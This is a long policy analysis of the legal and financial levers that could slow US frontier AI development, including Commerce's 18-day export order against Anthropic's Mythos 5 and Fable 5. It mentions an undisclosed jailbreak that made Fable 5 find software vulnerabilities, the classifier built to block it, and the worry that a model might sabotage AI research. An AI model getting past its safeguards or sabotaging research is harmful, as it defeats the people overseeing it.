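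Scarce credit may even have helped the largest developers. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The outlet attributed the drop to costlier borrowing, construction delays and the new export rule, which left more chips in the United States. With rents 30 percent lower, a developer with cash can rent 43 percent more chips for the same money. But Musk said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising, so the savings probably went mostly to inference and smaller experiments.

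A longer credit squeeze would slow AI development more, but only later. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing arrangements depended on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or could be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that was due by the end of September 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that 23.3 million AI chips would ship in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. Even if a lack of money cut the 2027 figure by a quarter, more chips would ship than in 2026.

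### How fast telecoms spending fell after 2000

Investment in the internet and telecoms peaked at 1.1 percent of American GDP, compared with 3.6 percent for AI, according to Parekh. Much of the internet and telecoms investment went into fiber-optic networks. The Nasdaq peaked on March 10, 2000, and had fallen 37 percent by late May, but American businesses kept raising their spending on communications equipment until around the end of the year.

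By October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost 78 percent of its value, and telecom companies' capital spending roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. If AI followed the same timing and share prices peaked in October 2026, spending on chips would start to fall in the summer of 2027, just after the six-month cutoff.

AI spending could fall quickly, because neoclouds depend on frequent borrowing, or slowly, because the largest developers hold so much cash. Either way, a company's equipment can keep running after the company fails. WorldCom, a large American telecom company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 and kept its network running while it reorganized. A bankrupt neocloud would likewise have reason to keep renting out its chips.

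### Whether divestment makes money more expensive

Divestment campaigns try to raise an industry's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money, by asking investors to sell their holdings in it. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares returned roughly 3 percentage points more a year than comparable shares. They argued that many institutions avoided these companies, so the remaining investors could demand a higher return. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi replied in 2017 that the companies' high profitability and cautious investment could explain the extra return.

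Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that divestment had been too small to change companies' investment decisions. When ethical investors sell, others buy the shares at a slightly lower price. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that raising the cost of capital by more than 1 percentage point would require divestment by investors holding over 80 percent of all investable wealth.

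Even the disputed 3-point effect wouldn't stop a frontier developer. If a company borrows to buy chips and repays the loan in equal yearly installments over five years, raising its interest rate from 8 to 11 percent increases each payment by only 8 percent.

Banks seem to have more influence than shareholders because they give borrowers new money directly. An Oxford University study by Xiaoyan Zhou, Christian Wilson and Ben Caldecott (2021) found that the interest margin on coal-mining loans rose by 54 percent over about a decade, though coal's worsening business prospects may explain much of that. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies whose banks adopted stricter exit policies borrowed less and were more likely to close plants. However, coal companies depend on bank loans far more than Google or Anthropic does, and the changes in coal lending took years.

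### Investors and lenders on the four tests

A bank or investor acting alone can lawfully refuse to provide new money, but it usually cannot recall money it has already provided unless the recipient breaks a condition. Those that act together risk antitrust lawsuits. Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production, and a federal judge let most of the case proceed in 2025.

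Investors can quickly refuse to provide funding, as neoclouds and OpenAI both found this autumn. But those investors were worried about getting their money back, not trying to slow frontier training, and would presumably invest at a lower price.

If investors and lenders refused new funding, the five largest developers could keep operating for at least six months on profits or savings, though this is least certain for OpenAI. A refusal to fund neoclouds and data-center builders would be harder to work around, but it would mainly reduce the computing power available from late 2027 onward.

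Joint restraint by lenders has also been fragile. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had promised to align their lending with climate goals, but the six largest American banks left within about a month of one another in the winter of 2024–25. The alliance closed in October 2025.

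## Government orders against particular AI models

A government can give a developer a direct order about a specific model, while banks and insurers can influence it only through its finances. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its two newest models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

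A government order against a model can restrict who uses it, who handles its weights, or whether the developer may train a successor. The June order restricted the use of two finished models by customers and by some of Anthropic's staff, but it didn't restrict training.

### A voluntary review, ten days earlier

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could fix their own systems first, and later added about 40 software companies.

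President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, developers may voluntarily show the government a powerful new model before release, and agencies have up to 30 days to examine its hacking abilities and other security risks. The order states that the section creating this review does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* credits the adviser David Sacks with keeping licensing out.

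Relations between Anthropic and the security agencies were already getting worse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials approved 111 more organizations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

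That release came on June 9. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials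 that evening or the next morning.

An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, without any details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him a letter was coming.

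Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Until further notice, the company needed an individual license to send either model abroad or provide it to a foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone, including Americans, by about 10 p.m.

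Amodei realized that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and he called Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If that account is right, Commerce used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the models from Americans too.

The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said that it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that White House officials called the order a last resort. Anthropic thought the technique exposed only minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its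 small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. Officials may have been reacting to Anthropic's attitude as much as to the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

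### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. The NSA and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, according to the US official. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

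On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

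| Who | Could use Mythos 5 again | Could use Fable 5 again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff who are US citizens or permanent residents | The order never barred them | The order never barred them |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | June 26 | June 30 |
| More than 100 approved organizations | June 26 | July 1 |
| The public | Anthropic never offered it | July 1 |

### Whether using a model is an export

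Export controls apply inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee. For example, if a chip company in California shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, that counts as an export to India.

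Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

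In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government had a plausible case, depending on what it was trying to control. A model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on them would affect only the staff who handle them.

The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular answers, and identified no controlled items that the answers would help to make.

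The hardest claim to defend is that any use of the model over the internet is an export. Under BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, letting someone use software remotely isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The industry has relied on these opinions ever since. The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill, would give BIS power over remote use, which implies that BIS doesn't already have it.

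Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because a foreign company might copy the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States isn't a deemed export.

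Lawyers also questioned the order's breadth. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Britons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented for an is-informed letter.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. In their letter, released by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same abilities. Even if Commerce skipped a step, a company would have trouble using this in court, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual law on challenging agency decisions.

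A free-speech claim would avoid that exemption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected encryption source code that a law professor wanted to post online. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI cited such precedents when he told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But Anthropic sells access to a model whose code it keeps secret, which is quite different from publishing code. Courts also give the government more room to regulate what software does than what it expresses.

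### Why no court decided the question

Anthropic had the best standing to sue but chose to negotiate. It had filed confidentially for its IPO weeks earlier and was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so a second lawsuit against the government would have been unwelcome. HSF Kramer suggests negotiating may also have been faster.

One customer, a legal software company called Legion LegalTech with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to throw out the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under the emergency-powers law. A difficulty with the second argument is that Lutnick relied on a different statute.

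Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before a judge had ruled on them. Courts usually dismiss a case about an order that is no longer in force, but they make an exception when the government could easily do the same thing again. The Supreme Court applied that exception in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) to a man whom the government had removed from its No Fly List. Commerce expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would help Legion use the exception. But an order that lasts 18 days will normally end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

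### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of the partial lifting, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the government had approved all of them. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on July 8.

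OpenAI complied with a request and never received an order like Anthropic's. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had shown that he could issue such an order if a company refused. Executives told Politico that they wanted clearer rules but feared that lobbying too hard could bring export controls on their own models.

The administration finished the framework for voluntary reviews in early August but didn't publish it. On August 3, five Democratic senators had sent officials a letter with nine questions and asked for answers within 30 days (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). The senators asked what legal authority officials relied on to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls, and how a company could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, and wrote that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the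 June order.

The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. In June, Commerce reserved the power to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. It set no end date for that power, so in December it can still reimpose them with another letter.

### The argument over licensing

Many critics say the administration has created a licensing system while denying it. In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called the order against Fable 5 the mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had disclaimed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier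 AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this the worst version of licensing because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

The administration says that the reviews are voluntary and that the June order responded to a specific security threat. This is formally correct, since Executive Order 14409 requires nothing of developers, and Lutnick's letter relied on a separate law and named only two models. A product recall also differs from a license to sell, because a manufacturer that recalls one product doesn't need permission to launch the next.

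Officials' remarks make the recall comparison hard to defend. One official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Lutnick later wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A developer with a model that strong would be reckless to release it without asking the administration first, regardless of what the executive order says.

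The critics are probably right about release. But neither the order nor the reviews require permission to train a model, so even a strict version of this system would license only the sale of frontier models and not their development.

### What the order did to development

Anthropic kept working on its models throughout the 18 days. It trained the new classifier, and it launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the controls ended. Sonnet 5 may have been nearly finished by June 12, so its launch is weak evidence that training runs continued during the ban. But the order did not require Anthropic to stop training models, and its American staff could lawfully have used Mythos 5 in their research.

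Lost sales were also too small to matter. Anthropic could still sell its older models, and it had recently raised $65 billion. The order did not noticeably discourage investors, who bought a record amount of the company's shares in November.

Reviews before release would have a similarly small effect. If officials took the full 30 days to review every model, each would reach customers up to a month late. But the delay wouldn't build up from one model to the next, because the developer could train the successor during the review. OpenAI had trained the newer Astra-6 by November. The senators suggested that uncertainty about approval might lead developers to "divert resources away from frontier work", which would slow them more. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has visibly done so.

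The order's ban on access by foreign staff was the part most likely to slow research. These staff lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and had to use older models or work without AI. Anthropic hasn't published how many of its researchers this affected. Many of its researchers were born abroad, but the ban didn't cover those who had become citizens or permanent residents.

Suppose foreign persons did 30 percent of the research work, and losing the new models halved their output. Total research labor would fall by 15 percent. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends on labor to the power of 0.55, software progress would slow by about 9 percent. Over two weeks, the company would lose a little more than one day of progress. If these researchers had lost the whole fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for an earlier version of Mythos, the loss would still be less than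 two days.

A broader order could slow development much more. Commerce could require a license before any foreign person handles the weights of a frontier model or the technology for training one. This would exclude many foreign researchers from the work instead of just taking away a tool. If foreign persons did 30 percent of the research and all of it stopped, progress would slow by 18 percent, so a developer would lose about one month of progress every six months. The loss would be smaller if colleagues or AI systems took over some of the work, but it could be larger if a few of those excluded were the only people who understood an important part of the training system.

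That order would also be easier to defend in court than the one Lutnick sent, because the weights are the technology itself and the defense wouldn't require stretching the meaning of "export" to cover a customer's question. Rozenshtein warns that it could keep out the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model and, over time, make it very difficult for American companies to recruit abroad. Researchers who left could also join a foreign developer. China would have much to gain. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States.

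Commerce could soften the ban by issuing licenses. Chip companies already obtain them for foreign engineers, and the June 26 letter exempted all of Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The size of the slowdown would therefore depend on how many people Commerce refused to license.

### Orders against models on the four tests

The Commerce Department has good legal grounds to control foreign persons' access to a model's weights, but doubtful grounds to control everyone's use of a model over the internet. Export law gives it no clear power to stop American staff from training a model in the United States.

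The Trump administration has shown that it will act quickly. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and both models were offline less than five hours later. But officials were worried about hacking, and Trump has opposed a general slowdown, so the administration might not use the same power to hold back training.

A developer can continue its research with American staff and the weights it already has, but it can't easily replace foreign researchers within six months. A ban on their access is therefore the hardest kind of order to work around.

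The June order lasted 18 days. A ban on foreign researchers would have to last for months to delay developers' progress by even a few weeks, and every large American developer would press the administration to end it.

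## Emergency powers and new laws to halt training

Export law gives no clear power to stop Americans from training a model in the United States, so a president who wanted to stop them would need another statute. The main candidates are the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Pentagon has also used procurement law against Anthropic by declaring it a risk to military supply chains.

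### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help industry supply the Korean War. The act, as published by GovInfo, lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other work and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense.

The priority power lets the government place rated orders, which a supplier generally has to accept and fill before unrated orders, at its usual price. In principle, the Pentagon could order so much computing from a developer that none was left for research. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that was for research, buying that half for six months would cost about $12.5 billion. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for everything it does under the Act in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).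 The Pentagon would also need a real defense use for the computing, so this power is better suited to redirecting work than stopping it.

The allocation power comes closer to authorizing a halt, and the government has used it to stop activities before. In October 1950, it banned the construction of new amusement buildings, such as bowling alleys and racetracks, to save materials for defense. In 1942, under an earlier law with very similar wording, it closed most American gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more useful metals. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, still objected that using the power to make data centers do less would be a "novel inversion", because it exists to make factories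 produce more.

In both cases, the ban freed resources that defense work needed. A president could likewise argue that defense work needs AI chips, which are scarce. Stopping a training run because the finished model might be dangerous would serve a different purpose. The government could argue that the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model with strong hacking abilities could threaten. No court has ruled on that argument.

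The Act also requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and there must be no other way to meet defense needs without significantly disrupting civilian supplies. Government lawyers might avoid this requirement by arguing that a halt governs the use of a facility, not the distribution of chips.

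The Defense Production Act also lets officials demand information. Biden used this power to require reports on training runs in his 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. Such reports could help officials enforce a halt.

The president can no longer use the Defense Production Act to seize a data center, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without relying on a statute, the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later.

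The Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. A stopgap spending bill moved the date from September 30 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law on September 2 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The Act last lapsed in October and November 2025, when agencies couldn't issue new rated contracts but could arguably place orders under existing ones (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). Some provisions are permanent (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). One protects companies from damages when they break a contract to obey an order under the Act, which would help a cloud company that had to cut off a developer.

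The Trump administration has used the Defense Production Act to expand production. Trump invoked it in June, citing limited capacity and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In October, he announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

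Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened on February 24 to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the legality would depend on exactly what Hegseth demanded, and that the Act's ambiguities helped both sides. Hegseth turned to procurement law instead.

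Congress may soon narrow the Act. H.R. 7688 would confine the Act's priority and allocation powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August.

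### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block or regulate dealings in property. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property.

These conditions fit a Chinese cloud customer much better than an American company training a model in Texas. The government could point to foreign shareholders, such as SoftBank in OpenAI, but that reasoning would bring almost every large American company under the Act. The government would also need to show a foreign threat. Chinese theft of a model might qualify, but the danger of losing control of a model built in America probably wouldn't.

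In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorize tariffs, which made ambitious uses of the Act harder. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic importance. The AI Futures Project's commenter argued that the same reasoning would defeat an emergency order on AI training. This is probably right about IEEPA, which doesn't mention computing, but less certain for the Defense Production Act, which expressly lets the president allocate facilities.

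Trump's 2020 attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, also relied on IEEPA. A judge blocked the first restrictions hours before they were due to start, partly because IEEPA exempts "informational materials". A developer might use that exemption to protect a model's answers, but it would help less in defending a training run.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

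Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers certain military purchases. The Pentagon used the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to order the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Neither law covers what a company trains or what it sells to private customers.

The contractor ban was the part that could have stopped Anthropic's work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the ban as covering business "unrelated to the military". Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all supply the Pentagon and rent computing to Anthropic. They kept supplying Anthropic, but if they had obeyed the ban literally, it would have lost most of its computing within days.

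In the San Francisco court's order, Judge Rita Lin called the evidence for the government's actions "slim". On August 27 she struck down the designation under the first law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the contractor ban and the government-wide ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

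The designation under the 2018 law has remained in effect so far because the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it while Anthropic's challenge was pending. The court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, in a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

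On September 25, the court upheld the designation by 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read "supply chain risk" to cover a supplier that might, even with good intentions, manipulate its product to deny the military a function. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, which the Pentagon would eventually need. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

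Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court hadn't ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

Anthropic says its designation as a risk cost it billions of dollars in business. But its IPO raised a record sum, and the dispute hasn't visibly slowed its training. A future administration could threaten a designation to demand safer development, just as the current one used it to demand fewer restrictions. That would pressure a developer that valued government sales, but wouldn't legally require it to stop training.

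| Power | What it does | Fit with a halt to training |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act priorities | Puts defense orders first | Redirects work |
| Defense Production Act allocation | Controls materials, services and facilities | Possible, but untested for this purpose |
| Defense Production Act information demands | Requires records and reports | Helps officials enforce a halt |
| IEEPA | Blocks dealings involving foreign interests | Poor, except for foreign customers or investors |
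| Supply-chain exclusion | Removes products from government systems | Reduces revenue only |

### Four ways to pace American developers

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed four ways to start within the United States.

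The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside the company. The government could require each developer to use all its computing for customer inference, which would stop training and experiments at once. Anthropic, which uses less than a third of its computing budget to serve customers, would have to find many more customers or leave chips idle. A developer might cheat by selling inference to a friendly company that used it to produce training data for the next model, so inspectors would need to know who the customers were.

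The second option would let some research continue. Lifland and colleagues suggest that at least 70 percent of computing could go to external inference and 25 percent to "transparent" safety research. Auditors would check that the developer published nearly all the code and results from this research, so they wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety. Having to publish would discourage the developer from using that computing to get ahead of its rivals.

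The developer could use the remaining 5 percent as it liked. For a company that had been spending half its computing on research, this would cut private research computing by 90 percent. If its research staff stayed the same, software progress would slow by about 65 percent under Greenblatt's formula. The slowdown might be smaller if the published research also improved the models' abilities.

A developer could still train a large model under this rule. OpenAI spent 9.6 percent of its research computing on final training runs in 2024. If research took half of its total computing, those runs needed about 5 percent of the total, which would use up the free allowance and leave no private computing for experiments. The limits would also weaken as companies bought more chips. If total computing tripled every year, then after about two years 5 percent would provide as much research computing as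 50 percent does today. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure models' abilities and adjust the percentages.

The third option would let developers use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least a certain time ago, perhaps nine months. In early December 2026, the cutoff would be early March, which would probably exclude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies could keep training new models, but couldn't immediately use each one to build the next. The delay would also give people more time to check whether a model would sabotage research before it was allowed to do any. One reader pointed out that the end of training is hard to define. A developer that keeps adjusting a model after release could argue about which version counts.

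The fourth option sets a maximum level of risk and lets outside assessors decide whether a developer is below it. Lifland and colleagues give the example of less than 1 percent existential risk a month. A developer at that limit all year would create an 11 percent risk, and five developers doing so independently would create a 45 percent risk. A real limit would therefore have to be much lower or apply to the industry as a whole. This option would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer method. But it needs the most preparation, and assessors could disagree widely about the numbers.

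Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with the pause if necessary, then moving to the second or third option, and then to the fourth. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version in which companies would move resources away from risky automated AI research only after that research crossed a set threshold.

### Whether the government could require this now

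Lifland and colleagues write that the government could require pacing today with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". This is plausible as a practical matter for the simplest pause, because officials would have to reach only a few companies, and each already keeps records of what its chips are doing. The other options need auditors with deep access to the companies. METR has had such access at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter.

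The claim is too strong as a legal matter. The president could sign an allocation order under the Defense Production Act tomorrow, and companies might obey it, as Anthropic obeyed the June export order. But a company that sued would have good arguments, and no existing law mentions training runs or shares of computing. One commenter replied that this hardly matters, because officials have already made AI companies delay releases without clear authority. That fairly describes the summer of 2026, but a company has less reason to give in when an order threatens all of its research than when it delays one product by a few weeks.

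### Bills in Congress and how long they take

Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by passing a law, but none of the main proposals would give officials direct power to stop training.

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require federal evaluation of advanced AI systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for unlawful deployment | Indirect |
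| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data-center bill | Stop building or upgrading large data centers until Congress enacts safeguards | Slows growth but leaves working data centers running |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Let the government block a model by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Possible only through a court |

Even the first bill's fine of $1 million a day would be small for a frontier developer, at less than 1 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

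Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than a bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft wouldn't require outside evaluators to have a license, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe would make the power hard to use early. A training run's danger may become clear only when developers test the finished model, too late for the government to stop the run.

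The commenter who doubted the president's authority estimated that a new law would take four to six years to become an enforceable rule, including time to set up an agency and collect public comments. Congress can move much faster after a disaster, and it can write a prohibition into the law itself.

| Law | Starting point | Time until the president signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy | 18 days |
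| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | September 11 attacks | 45 days |
| TikTok divestment law, 2024 | The bill's introduction | 50 days |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Enron's bankruptcy | 8 months |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy | 22 months |

These laws all passed, so they overstate how quickly Congress usually acts. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A contested bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump rejected the AI companies' calls in September for a slowdown, and he could veto a bill, which would then become law only if two-thirds of each house voted to override him. A law that halts training within six months is therefore unlikely without a disaster.

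Passing a law on AI training may not be enough, because a president could decline to enforce it, as Trump did with the TikTok law. That law gave the app's Chinese owner 270 days to sell, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. TikTok went offline for less than a day. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and extended that instruction until a deal for the American business closed a year later.

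### Grounding an airliner and pausing virus research

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the model's second crash in five months. China, the European Union and many others had already grounded it. The FAA could act the same day it decided to because the law already gave it emergency powers over unsafe aircraft.

The grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months, but Boeing kept building the plane for the first ten. By December 2019, it had about 400 finished planes in storage. The ban on flying the plane didn't stop production until Boeing had too little reason to continue. An order that takes an AI model out of service would leave its developer even freer to keep developing new ones, since models need almost no physical storage space.

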